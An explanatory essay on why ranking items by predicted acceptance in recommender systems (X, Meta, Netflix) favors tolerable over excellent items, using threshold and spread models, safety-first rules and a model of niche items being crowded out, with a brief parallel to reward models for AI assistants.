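# Why optimizing predicted acceptance yields tolerable rather than excellent recommendations

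## What recommenders predict and what users want from them

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a catalog too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders choose the films on a Netflix home page, the next short video on Facebook and the posts in a feed on X. Most large recommenders rank items by the predicted probability that the person will do something with them, such as press play, watch to the end or leave a like. One objection is that this favors items most people find tolerable over items some people would find excellent.

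A hypothetical streaming service has two films. About 90% of people who start the first one finish it, but few of them remember much about it a month later. Half of those who start the second give up on it, and the other half count it among the best films they have seen. If the service ranks films by the predicted chance that a viewer will finish them, the first scores 0.9 and the second 0.5, so the service puts the first at the top of the page.

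Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the films are worth to viewers. If, on a scale from 0 to 10, the first film is worth 6 to those who finish it and 3 to those who quit, its average is 5.7. If the second is worth 10 to those who finish it and 2 to those who quit, its average is 6.0, and the service has put the worse film first. But if the second film is worth only 1 to those who quit, its average drops to 5.5 and the service's ranking is right. The completion rates are 0.9 and 0.5 in both cases, so a service that has only those rates cannot determine which film to rank first.

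### From candidates to a ranked list

Recommender systems work in much the same way across platforms. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public account of how the company selects short videos, describes the steps. The system first collects reels a user might be interested in, and a lightweight model cuts these to roughly 10 to 100. Other models then predict how long the user would watch each reel and whether they would watch to the end, like it, hide it or ask for less of the same. Finally, the system scores the reels and sorts them by score.

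X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow the last step more closely. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the main timeline, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, and a model predicts 15 probabilities for each, one per kind of action. A weighted sum turns them into a single number:

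$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $k$ on this post, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform has given that action. Meta's engineers call their version the value formula. When Twitter first published its own in 2023, no major social platform had done so before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

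According to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply, 3% of a repost and 20% of a like. It scores 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.40. Another has no chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 60% of a like, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The first post ranks higher because it might start a conversation. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the first post now scores 0.23 and ranks below the second. But such reversals seem to be rare among real posts. When Li and Gao applied X's new weights in a simulation built on posts about the 2024 US election, the order barely changed (its rank correlation with the old order was 0.995).

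Ranking algorithms usually adjust the weighted sum further. The code that Bekavac and Mayer read multiplies the score by a default of 0.75 for a post from an account the user does not follow and by another 0.75 for a reply, so a reply from such an account keeps about 56% of its score. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe the core of a ranking algorithm as "typically a linear combination of engagement predictions", often with hundreds of extra terms around it.

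Li and Gao point out that this formula combines forecasts with value judgments. The platform can check the predicted probabilities against what users go on to do, but the weights are its judgment of what each action is worth, and its logs don't show the correct values. Even for the narrower goal of bringing back the most users, Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to choose the weights.

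### What a platform can observe

An *acceptance* is a yes-or-no act by which a user takes what is offered, such as a click, a finished video, or a press of the play button. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) defines Netflix's "take-rate" as the fraction of recommendations that result in a play, so it counts only acceptances. *Completion* means playing or reading an item to the end, and many systems treat it as a sign of approval. *Engagement* is broader and covers any measured action on an item, including graded ones such as watch time and social ones such as comments and shares. The platform can log all of these for every user and every item it shows, as a by-product of running the service.

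*Value* is the degree to which an item is good for the user. Economists call it utility. Nobody observes it directly, and users themselves may know it only roughly. The closest measure is a *reflective rating*, the judgment a user gives after the experience when asked to consider it. Platforms mostly collect these ratings through *item-level surveys*, which ask a sample of users about one specific item they have just seen.

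*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tested three such questions at Meta. One asked "Was this video worth your time?", with five answers from "Completely" to "Not at all". Another asked to what extent the video matched the user's interests, and the third asked how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it. The questions appeared at random right after a video, whether the user had watched or skipped it. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries. That is a lot for a survey but very little for a recommender, since Facebook ranks feeds for more than 2 billion users, by Meta's own count. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that surveys on its video surfaces collect thousands of answers a day.

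These answers also involve only a little reflection. A question that appears seconds after a video records a first impression, and would miss the difference between a film people forget within a month and one they keep recommending to friends.

*Retention* is whether users come back to a service, measured over days or months. Bakhshi and colleagues count a user as retained if they watch more than a minimal amount of video the next day. A platform can observe retention for every user, but someone who returns on Tuesday may have seen many items on Monday, so it is hard to tell which of them contributed to the return. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call retention their "north star" but conclude that optimizing for it alone is impractical.

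### Why platforms rank on behavior

Netflix used to treat recommendation as predicting ratings. When its main business was sending DVDs by post, a rating from one to five stars was the main sign that a member had watched a film at all, and the company ran a public competition to predict those ratings more accurately. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that streaming let Netflix record what each member watches, when and on which device, and which recommendations they pass over. They add that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, so getting a member to play something within that time matters a good deal to the business. Netflix later replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down (*Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*), so even the explicit rating became a yes or no.

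*Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on a 2008 paper by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, gives three reasons to use behavioral signals over ratings: they come in greater volume, they avoid the ambiguity of rating scales (one person's three stars may be another's four), and they reflect what people do instead of what they say. Ratings can be missing or slow to arrive. Many Netflix members finish a show and never give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as Pan and colleagues note, and a member may take weeks to finish it.

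*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Xu, Badam and colleagues, 2021) supports using surveys despite their sparsity because they carry information that engagement data lack. The usual workaround for the sparsity is to train a model on the few available answers and use it to predict how everyone else would have answered. Meta includes such a prediction in its value formula for Reels. These predictions can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Surveys still have an advantage over behavioral data because the platform chooses whom to ask. A small fraction of users often produces most of the clicks and comments, and a random sample of users does not overrepresent them in the same way.

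Ranking on behavior also works, if the goal is to keep people on the service. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed ordered mostly by time. Over three months, those users' time on the service fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The normal feeds used much besides predicted engagement, so it can't be credited with the whole difference. Still, critics of predicted acceptance have to account for the fact that people used these services less without personalized ranking.

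The behavior a recommender is built to maximize also matters. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time. Maximizing clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. The company reported a short-term drop in clicks and a long-term gain in retention.

### Three claims inside one objection

The objection that optimizing predicted acceptance yields tolerable rather than excellent recommendations combines three claims that can be true or false independently. Stating them requires two more terms. The *bar* is the level of value above which a user accepts an item. *Spread* is how much an item's value varies across users or occasions, or in the system's estimate.

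- (a) Acceptance ignores how far an item exceeds the bar.
- (b) Ranking by the chance of acceptance favors items with low spread.
- (c) What people accept differs from what they later judge good.

For (a), a streaming service might correctly predict that a viewer is certain to finish either of two films, though one is worth 6 to her and the other 10. Because her chance of finishing is the same for both, ranking by that chance does not favor the one she would love. Better forecasting would not help, since the forecast is already correct. Pan and colleagues describe the simplest reward for training a recommender as 1 if the member clicks and 0 otherwise, so a click on a film she loves and a click on one she finds passable are both rewarded with 1. Using a weighted sum of many actions reduces this problem somewhat. Participants in the workshop had found that actions which take more effort or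 intent, such as a bookmark or a repost with a comment, tend to be more valuable for retention than quick ones. Such an action may set a higher bar, but it does not distinguish between the items that clear it.

Claim (b) is about a viewer the service has little data on. Her predicted chances of finishing the two films are 0.9 and 0.5. The second film loses even in the version of the example where its average value is higher, because so much of that value goes to half the audience. Claim (b) holds only if the typical item is good enough for users to accept. Where most items fall short, an item needs a wide spread in value to have any chance of being accepted. Personalization also weakens (b). Once the service can identify the people who love the second film, their predicted chance of finishing it rises toward 1 and the penalty for spread disappears. Claim (a) still holds, since those same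 people would finish the first film too.

Claims (a) and (b) can hold even if every viewer finishes exactly the films worth finishing. Claim (c) drops that assumption. Someone who admires difficult films might come home tired, play something easy, and later wish she had not. Even a precise measurement of her viewing would then be a poor guide to the film's value to her. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which the algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's stated values. That fits (c), although the researchers compared posts with each person's general values, not with a rating of each post.

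Because of these differences, a finding can support one claim without affecting another. Evidence that people are unhappy with videos they clicked on supports (c), but it has no bearing on (a), which concerns viewers who are content but could have been happier. A service that completely eliminated the problem in (c), so that nobody ever regretted a click, might still recommend videos that users would rate six out of ten when it could have recommended ones they would rate ten.

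### Reward models for assistants

Like the developers of a recommender, the developers of an AI assistant have to choose which human signal to train on. They usually use human feedback to train a *reward model*, which scores the assistant's answers, and then train the assistant to score higher. The feedback may be an acceptance, as when a programmer keeps a suggested line of code, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It may also be a *pairwise comparison*, a judgment that one of two answers is better, without saying by how much. Pan and colleagues use a similar term at Netflix, where they train the recommender on a "proxy reward" computed from plays, completions and thumbs. But a recommender can only reorder films that already exist, whereas training against a reward model changes what the assistant writes. If the feedback does not distinguish an excellent answer from an acceptable one, training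 may do little to make the assistant produce the excellent one.

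## Why the chance of acceptance ignores how good an item is

Suppose a user accepts every item whose quality reaches a threshold and rejects the rest. Acceptance then doesn't depend on how far an item exceeds the threshold. With one more assumption, we can also show when ranking by acceptance favors items with low spread in quality. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) uses the same kind of rule for one type of simulated user, which gives feedback of +1 if some attribute of an item reaches a threshold and −1 if it does not.

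The argument runs as follows.

1. An item has some value to a user, and value comes in degrees.
2. The user accepts the item if its value exceeds a bar $t$, and otherwise declines it.
3. The system correctly predicts how often users will accept each item, and ranks items by that number.
4. So an item's rank depends only on how often its value exceeds $t$.
5. So an item's rank stays the same if it becomes better for people who already accept it.

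The conclusion holds however the values are distributed. By the same reasoning, a film would keep its rank if it became much worse for the people who decline it.

Standard measures of a recommender's accuracy also ignore how good an item is. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) studies a model in which each item either satisfies a user or does not. In that model, the usual accuracy measure equals the expected number of satisfying items. If a passable film counts as satisfying, a list of ten passable films and a list of ten superb ones both score 10.

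### Two items and a moving bar

To see what happens to items with high or low spread, suppose that an item's value follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the square root of the variance. The chance of acceptance is then

$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m-t}{s}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve falls below the point $z$ standard deviations above the mean, so $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, $\Phi(1)$ is 84% and $\Phi(2)$ is 98%. The fraction inside the brackets is how far the item's average is above the bar, measured in units of the item's spread.

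Suppose two items are rated on a value scale with no highest or lowest score. Item A averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and item B averages 7 with a standard deviation of 4.

| Bar $t$ | Share who accept A | Share who accept B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 69% |
| 6 | 50% | 60% |
| 8 | 2% | 40% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 31% |

With the bar at 5, a system that ranks by acceptance puts A first, although B is better on average. 31% of users value B above 9, but only 0.1% value A that highly. Users who accept B get an average value of 9.0 from it, compared with 6.3 for those who accept A. Ranking by acceptance penalizes spread so heavily here that an item whose value varied as much as B's would need an average of 9 to tie with A.

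With the bar at 8, the order reverses. Hardly anyone would accept A, but 40% of users would accept B because of its wide spread. The order switches at a bar of about 5.67, where 63% of users would accept each item.

Extra spread lowers an item's chance of acceptance if its average is above the bar and raises it if its average is below. So when typical items fall short of the bar, ranking by acceptance favors items with more spread. But it ignores how far an item exceeds the bar no matter where the bar is.

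### Where the spread comes from

The standard deviation in the formula can come from three places, and the remedy depends on which.

Users differ, and some may adore B while others can't stand it. Occasions differ too, since a person who would love B on a Saturday might find it unbearable after a long day at work. The third source is the service's uncertainty about how good a film is. A film released yesterday may be about equally good for everyone, but the service can only roughly estimate its value until people have watched it. The 31% is then the service's probability that the film is worth more than 9.

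*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) allows for variation between occasions, such as changes of mood, but assumes that it is small, and even smaller for important choices. The users it models also know only part of an item's value before they choose. If they judge that part against a threshold, a click shows only that it was good enough.

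When the three sources are independent, their variances add. B's variance of 16 might consist of 12 from differences between users, 3 from the system's uncertainty and 1 from differences between occasions. Suppose personalization becomes perfect, so that the service can predict exactly what each item is worth to each user on average. This removes the 12 and the 3, reducing B's standard deviation from 4 to 1. A user to whom B is worth 11 on average is then practically certain to accept it. If A is still worth 6 to her, with a standard deviation of 1, she accepts it 84% of the time, so the service correctly shows her B. Another user, to whom B is worth 3 on average, accepts it 2% of the time and correctly gets A.

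An item's value to a user still varies between occasions, and this variation can put the worse item first. An item worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, has a 99.9% chance of acceptance. An item worth 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, has a 99.0% chance and ranks below it. The gap is so small that a slight prediction error could decide which one the user sees.

If the service also knew her mood, every chance of acceptance would be 0 or 1. Spread would no longer matter, and every item above the bar would tie at 1.

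### Where the bar comes from

A user who says yes to anything good enough is doing what economists call satisficing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option. Instead, they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take the first satisfactory option they find.

Simon gave the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 would both count as "very satisfactory", though a rational seller would prefer $25,000. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000. He added that a yes-or-no scale may be a good approximation if money above the acceptable price adds little to the seller's satisfaction.

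The reply about timing does not apply to a recommender, which has all its candidates at once and chooses the order in which the user sees them. A viewer who takes the first acceptable film gets whichever one the service put first, so she is in effect relying on the service to find the good ones. The reply about satisfaction might apply. If a great film satisfies people hardly more than a decent one, a service loses little by recording only whether they accepted it, but acceptance data cannot show whether that is true.

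Simon used a yes-or-no scale mainly because it saves effort. By looking only for a clearly good move, he reduced about $10^{24}$ possible continuations of a chess position to fewer than 100. A recommender has much less need to save effort this way, since it already computes several predictions for every candidate, but it lacks data on how good the accepted items were.

Simon also expected the bar to rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when they struggle to. In an appendix, Simon worked out that a fully informed house seller should set each day's bar at the price the seller could expect to get by waiting. By the same reasoning, someone browsing films should set her bar at the point where the expected gain from looking at one more title is just enough to justify the effort of looking.

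This movement could correct the ranking. Suppose that every film a viewer finds is like A, that she can judge each one on sight, and that looking at one more title takes time and patience worth 0.2 points of value. Her best bar is then about 6.5, and she would accept 31% of films like A and 55% of films like B. A service that ranks by acceptance would therefore put B first once it had B to offer. If another look takes a full point, though, her best bar drops to about 5.1, and she would accept 82% of films like A and 68% of films like B, so A would rank first. The order switches when another look takes about 0.59 points.

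Safe items have the advantage when users are too tired or impatient to keep looking, which is probably common when people watch television in the evening. Netflix's typical member soon loses interest in choosing and seems to find further searching tiresome.

### When acceptances add up to value

So far we have assumed that people accept an item if and only if they value it above $t$. If the chance of acceptance instead rises steadily with value, a large number of yes-or-no answers can reveal how good an item is on average.

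*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) traces this point to a 2011 paper on voting by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia. In the model they describe, each person votes for one option. The chance that a person votes for an option equals its utility to them, and each person's utilities sum to 1. A single vote doesn't show how strongly the voter feels, but people who value an option at 0.6 vote for it twice as often as people who value it at 0.3, so the number of votes is an unbiased estimate of the option's total utility.

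As Gölz and colleagues point out, the argument extends to any straight-line relation. If a user accepts an item of value $v$ with probability $a + bv$, where $b$ is positive, then across all users

$$P(\text{accept}) = a + b\,m$$

An item's acceptance rate now depends only on its average value, not on the standard deviation, so the item accepted most often is also the best on average. This requires $a$ and $b$ to be the same for every item.

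A bar that varies can produce such a line. Suppose each viewer's bar is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 on a given evening, so that she accepts a film worth 6 to her 60% of the time. Of the streaming service's two films, one is worth 6 to 90% of viewers and 3 to the rest, and the other is worth 10 to half of them and 2 to the other half. Viewers would accept the first film 57% of the time and the second 60% of the time, so the better film would rank first. If the second film were worth only 1 to the people who dislike it, its acceptance rate would fall to 55%, and the first film would rightly rank higher.

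On an open-ended scale, the line has to flatten somewhere, because a probability cannot exceed 1. This viewer always accepts a film worth 10 and would always accept one worth 15, so her acceptances don't distinguish between them.

Researchers usually assume an S-shaped curve, which starts flat, steepens and flattens again. Gölz and colleagues show that the straight-line result fails for the S-shaped curve they use to model pairwise comparisons. In the upper part, where the curve is flattening, a point of extra value adds less to the chance of acceptance than a lost point takes away, so spread hurts an item. The reverse is true in the lower part, where the curve is steepening, so spread helps. The same happens more abruptly on either side of a sharp bar.

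*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses the same distinction in a proof about how far an election winner's average utility can fall below that of the best option. In that proof, which way the curve bends depends on the number of options. For example, if a voter is 20 times as likely to choose an option of the highest possible utility as one of the lowest, the curve bends upward throughout when there are 21 or more options.

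The effect of spread in people's opinions therefore depends on how a platform defines acceptance. If a service predicts whether someone will finish a video that is already playing, the chance is often high, and spread lowers it. If it predicts whether someone will pick one title from a page of forty, every title's chance is low, and a film that a few people badly want to see may score higher than one that everybody finds all right.

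Even without a straight line, a shifting bar reduces the penalty for spread. If a user's bar varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around $t$ with standard deviation $n$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m-t}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}\right)$$

As $n$ grows, an item's own spread matters less and the ranking gets closer to a ranking by average value. When the average bar is 5, A and B tie at $n = 2$. If the bar varies more than that, B ranks first.

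Platforms can get some of this effect by counting several acts with different thresholds. Suppose users finish an item if it is worth more than 5 to them and share it if it is worth more than 9. With finishing weighted at 1, any weight above about 0.49 on sharing puts B ahead of A. Each further act adds another step to the score, and many evenly spaced steps would approximate a straight line. But a platform can't tell from its logs where the steps are. It would need reflective ratings of the same items from the same users.

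### When a bad recommendation is costly

One could still defend ranking by acceptance as sensible caution, because a bad recommendation may hurt a user more than an excellent one helps her. A might then be the right choice even though B is better on average.

Finance has a rule of the same form. In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (Econometrica, 1952), A. D. Roy proposed choosing the portfolio with the smallest chance of disaster, defined as a return below $d$. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of avoiding disaster is $\Phi((m-d)/s)$, which is the acceptance formula with $d$ in place of $t$.

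The fraction inside the brackets is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a benchmark (here $d$) divided by the standard deviation. When returns follow a bell curve, Roy's rule amounts to ranking by this ratio. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts the rule to returns that don't follow a bell curve.

*Comment*, a published note on the safety-first principle, contrasts Roy's aim with that of Harry Markowitz, the other founder of portfolio theory. Markowitz's investor maximizes expected utility, while Roy's tries to avoid ruin. Avoiding ruin is a reasonable goal for someone who could lose everything, because a ruined investor has no money left to recover with, but a viewer who picks a bad film loses only an evening and can try again.

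In the example of A and B, suppose an item does harm when its value is below 0. B then harms 4% of its users and A about one in a billion. B's average of 7 already includes those harmful cases at their values on the scale, so caution would justify choosing A only if each harmful case were about 25 points worse than the scale records. That might be true of medical advice, but it is hard to believe of films.

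Even where caution is right, ranking by acceptance is a poor way to achieve it, because users' bar for accepting an item is rarely the point where harm begins. An item that 84% of users accept might harm all of the other 16%, while an item that 69% accept might merely bore the rest. Ranking by acceptance puts the harmful item first. When users set a high bar, it also favors items whose value varies widely, which a cautious ranking would avoid.

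A better approach is to predict outcomes as accurately as possible and bring in the costs afterwards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a choice between acting and not acting when the outcome may be good or bad. If the costs of the two possible errors are $c_{FP}$ for acting wrongly and $c_{FN}$ for wrongly failing to act, the best rule is to act when the probability of a good outcome is at least

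$$\tau = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If making a bad recommendation does four times as much harm as missing a good one, the threshold for recommending an item is an 80% chance of a good outcome. With the bar at 5 and acceptance counted as a good outcome, A passes at 84% and B fails at 69%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and both pass. The threshold expresses caution as a number that people can inspect and argue about. The same service could use a high threshold for health advice and a low one for comedy.

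Gans also argues against weighting some errors more heavily in training, because a model trained that way can lose distinctions between cases that no later adjustment can restore. He makes an exception for people who find it too demanding to apply the threshold themselves, since a system that has already applied it may serve them better. This exception has little force for recommenders, where the platform applies the threshold. The example includes only good and bad outcomes, so it doesn't address how good an item is. A service that aims for both caution and excellence needs a separate prediction for each.

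Users can be cautious too. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), people who dislike risk may stick to items similar to ones they already know, accepting a lower expected value for less uncertainty. The recommender in that model gives them information about the value of other items. A viewer who hesitates over B because she can't tell whether she would like it may need a better description of the film more than a safer film.

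When some risks are unacceptable, a service can require a minimum level of safety and then choose the best option that meets it. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, develops such a rule, called lexicographic safety-first, for farmers who could not withstand a very bad harvest. If a service allowed a 5% chance of harm, A and B would both qualify, and the service would choose B for its higher average. If the limit were 1%, only A would qualify.

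## Why safe popular items crowd out niche ones

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that, like most, shows several titles at once and learns from what each viewer picks. It finds that if the niche audience is small enough, the platform gets the most acceptances by never showing niche items to anyone. This happens even though the design ought to help niche films, because a viewer can ignore a title that doesn't appeal to her, and her choices reveal whether she is one of the few who would love it.

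### A popular type and a niche type

In the model, the platform shows a user two items on each visit, and she picks one of them or neither. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth $(1-p)/p$ to a small fraction $p$ of users, the fans, and −1 to everyone else. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Averaged across all users, a niche item is worth 0, the same as picking nothing. The platform knows all these numbers, but it doesn't know who the fans are.

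On any given visit, each option's value also includes a random amount that averages zero, and the user picks whichever option is worth most to her at that moment. Besbes and colleagues use the standard logit model of choice, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to $e^v$, where $v$ is its average value. Picking nothing has $v = 0$ and so a weight of 1. If the two items have average values $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

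$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{e^{v_1}+e^{v_2}}{1+e^{v_1}+e^{v_2}}, \qquad E(\text{value}) = \ln\left(1+e^{v_1}+e^{v_2}\right)$$

Here "accept" means she picks either item, which Besbes and colleagues count as engagement. The expected value is that of her best option, which may be to pick nothing.

| | Two popular items | One popular, one niche |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fan accepts | 84.5% | nearly 100% |
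| Chance that anyone else accepts | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Expected value to a fan | 1.86 | about $(1-p)/p$ |
| Expected value to anyone else | 1.86 | 1.41 |

The difference between acceptance and value would be even clearer if the platform had only one slot. As $p$ shrinks toward zero, a popular item and a niche item both approach an expected value of 1.31 across all users, but users accept the popular item 73% of the time and the niche item only 27% of the time.

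### Why the platform never looks for fans

To find fans of niche items, the platform has to show those items to people who probably dislike them. If a user is not a fan, a mixed list lowers the chance of acceptance on that visit by about 9 percentage points. If a user turns out to be a fan, the platform can raise the chance of acceptance on later visits by at most 15.5 points, from 84.5% to 100%.

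Whether looking for niche fans increases acceptances depends on how many fans there are and how much weight the platform gives to later visits. The model sets this weight with a discount factor, which is the weight of each visit relative to the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future visits together count as much as 99 visits today. Even a single mixed list that revealed a user's taste perfectly would then bring in extra acceptances only if more than about 0.57% of users, or one in 175, were fans. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about one in 18. Besbes and colleagues prove that however much weight the platform gives to later visits, there is a share of fans below which it gets the most acceptances by showing two popular items on every visit.

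How much the fans love niche items hardly affects this calculation, because a fan's chance of acceptance can rise by at most 15.5 percentage points, whether she values a niche item at 9 or 99.

Besbes and colleagues propose a different policy, which starts every user on a mixed list. The platform keeps a running estimate of the probability that she is a fan, beginning at $p$. If she has picked the niche item on $S$ visits and passed it over on $F$ visits, the estimate is

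$$\left(1+\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\rho_2^{S}(1-\rho_2)^{F}}{\rho_1^{S}(1-\rho_1)^{F}}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\rho_1$ is the chance that a fan picks the niche item from a mixed list and $\rho_2$ is the chance that anyone else does. The platform keeps showing mixed lists while the estimate is at least $p$ and otherwise switches to two popular items.

When fans are rare and value niche items enormously, $\rho_1$ is almost 1 and $\rho_2$ is 9%. A user who passes over the first niche item is almost certainly not a fan, so the platform stops showing her niche items. People who are not fans see 1.1 mixed lists on average, so a patient platform loses very little by showing them niche items at first.

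Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with showing only popular items, in the limit as the share of fans approaches zero:

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform with a discount factor of 0.99 could raise value by half while losing about one acceptance in 800. A platform that counts only the current visit would lose more than a tenth of its acceptances.

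### Who gets the extra value

The gains in the table go entirely to the fans. With two popular items, every user's expected value is $\ln(1+2e)$, or 1.86. Fans are a fraction $p$ of users, and on a single visit with a mixed list they get about $1/p$ each, so they add about 1 to the average however few they are. Everyone else, nearly the whole population, gets 1.41, which is 24% less than with two popular items. The average is therefore 2.41, 29.3% more than 1.86.

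Most of that loss disappears with more patience. At a discount factor of 0.99, non-fans lose only about 0.3%, because they soon go back to popular items. Fans still add 1 to the average, bringing it to 2.86, which is 53.4% higher than before.

These results depend on niche items being worth more to each fan as fans become rarer. With 1% fans, a niche item has to be worth 99 to each of them, in a model where random variation between occasions typically changes an item's value by about 1.3. If it were worth 9, still nine times as much as a popular item, exploring would raise average value by only 3.6% on the patient platform and lower it by 20% on the impatient one. The patient platform would also get slightly more acceptances by exploring, because 1% is above its break-even share of fans. The impatient platform would still get the most acceptances by showing only popular items, which would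 also be better for users on average.

Besbes and colleagues test their assumptions in simulations where the value of niche items follows a Pareto distribution with a mean of 0, a minimum of −1, and a long tail of high values. The platform has no information about this distribution. It shows mixed lists for a fixed number of visits, counts which type the user picks more often, and then fills both slots with that type. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a long enough tail, this policy raises value substantially and hardly changes engagement.

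A parameter $\xi$ sets the length of the tail. The table below, calculated from the distribution, shows the share of users who prefer niche items to popular ones and the average value those users get from niche items. The last column shows the most any policy could add to average value, even if the platform knew every user's taste from the start.

| $\xi$ | Users who prefer niche items | Average value to them | Largest possible gain |
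|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 2 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 4 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 200 | 51% |

In the simulations, the platform does not need detailed knowledge, but a 50% gain still requires a tiny group of users with enormous values. At $\xi = 0$, where tastes are more ordinary, a mixed list on a single visit lowers average value by about 12%.

The model gives good reason to think that maximizing acceptances can shut out niche items. Its estimate of the harm is much less reliable, because it depends on how much the keenest fans gain from them, which acceptance data don't measure.

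### Scoring the list instead of the items

The ranking systems described so far score each item separately. A service could instead score whole lists, for example by the chance that the user accepts at least one item. The two methods can produce very different lists.

Chen and Karger (2006) studied this difference in search engines in *Less is More*. Ranking documents by their probability of relevance maximizes the expected number of relevant results. But someone who searches for "Trojan horse" may mean the malware or the Greek legend. If every result on the page is about malware, a reader interested in the legend finds nothing useful. One relevant result is often enough, so they tried to maximize the chance that the top ten contains at least one relevant result.

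Finding the best possible list is computationally intractable, so they built it one result at a time. The chance that at least one of the first two results is relevant is

$$P(r_1 \text{ or } r_2) = P(r_1) + P(\text{not } r_1)\,P(r_2 \mid \text{not } r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ stand for the relevance of each result. Once the engine has chosen the first result, only the last factor depends on the second. The engine should therefore choose the second result as if the first had turned out to be irrelevant, the third as if the first two had, and so on. If the malware page was no use, another malware page probably won't be either, and a page about the legend moves up.

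On 249 test queries, this method raised the share of queries with at least one relevant result in the top ten from 79.1% to 83.5%, but the average share of relevant results among the ten fell from 33.3% to 26.9%. Chen and Karger also tried the opposite aim, making all ten results relevant. This raised the share of queries with ten relevant results from 2.0% to 8.4%, but lowered the share with at least one to 67.1%.

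*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* applies similar reasoning to recommenders. It borrows an example from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck, in which a viewer watches romances 70% of the time and action films the other 30%. Suppose that on any evening she would accept half the films in the genre she wants and none in the other. Each romance then has a 35% chance of acceptance and each action film 15%, so a system that scores each film separately fills a list of ten with romances. She can watch only one film in an evening, so she would be better off with six romances and four action films. That mix raises her chance of finding at least one acceptable film from 70% to 97%, even though the expected number of acceptable films falls from 3.5 to 2.7.

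The gain comes from diminishing returns. A tenth romance is almost useless to someone who already has nine, but an action film helps on the evenings when she doesn't want a romance. The same model explains why grocery stores give more space to ice cream than to milk, even though more shoppers want milk, because almost any milk will do and people are particular about ice cream. If each milk satisfied 90% of the shoppers who wanted milk, and each ice cream satisfied 20% of those who wanted ice cream, a large store should stock about ten times as many ice creams as milks.

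The best mix is different if the aim is to maximize the value of the film she ends up watching. When values within a genre follow an exponential distribution, a long list should match her habits, with 70% romances. When exceptional films are more common, as in one of the paper's Pareto distributions, the share of romances rises to about 84%, because one more romance might be far better than all the others. By contrast, if she would accept the same fraction of films in either genre, a long list that maximizes the chance of at least one acceptance approaches an even split. Scoring the whole list by that chance can therefore give less common tastes a place, but it ignores how good the accepted film is.

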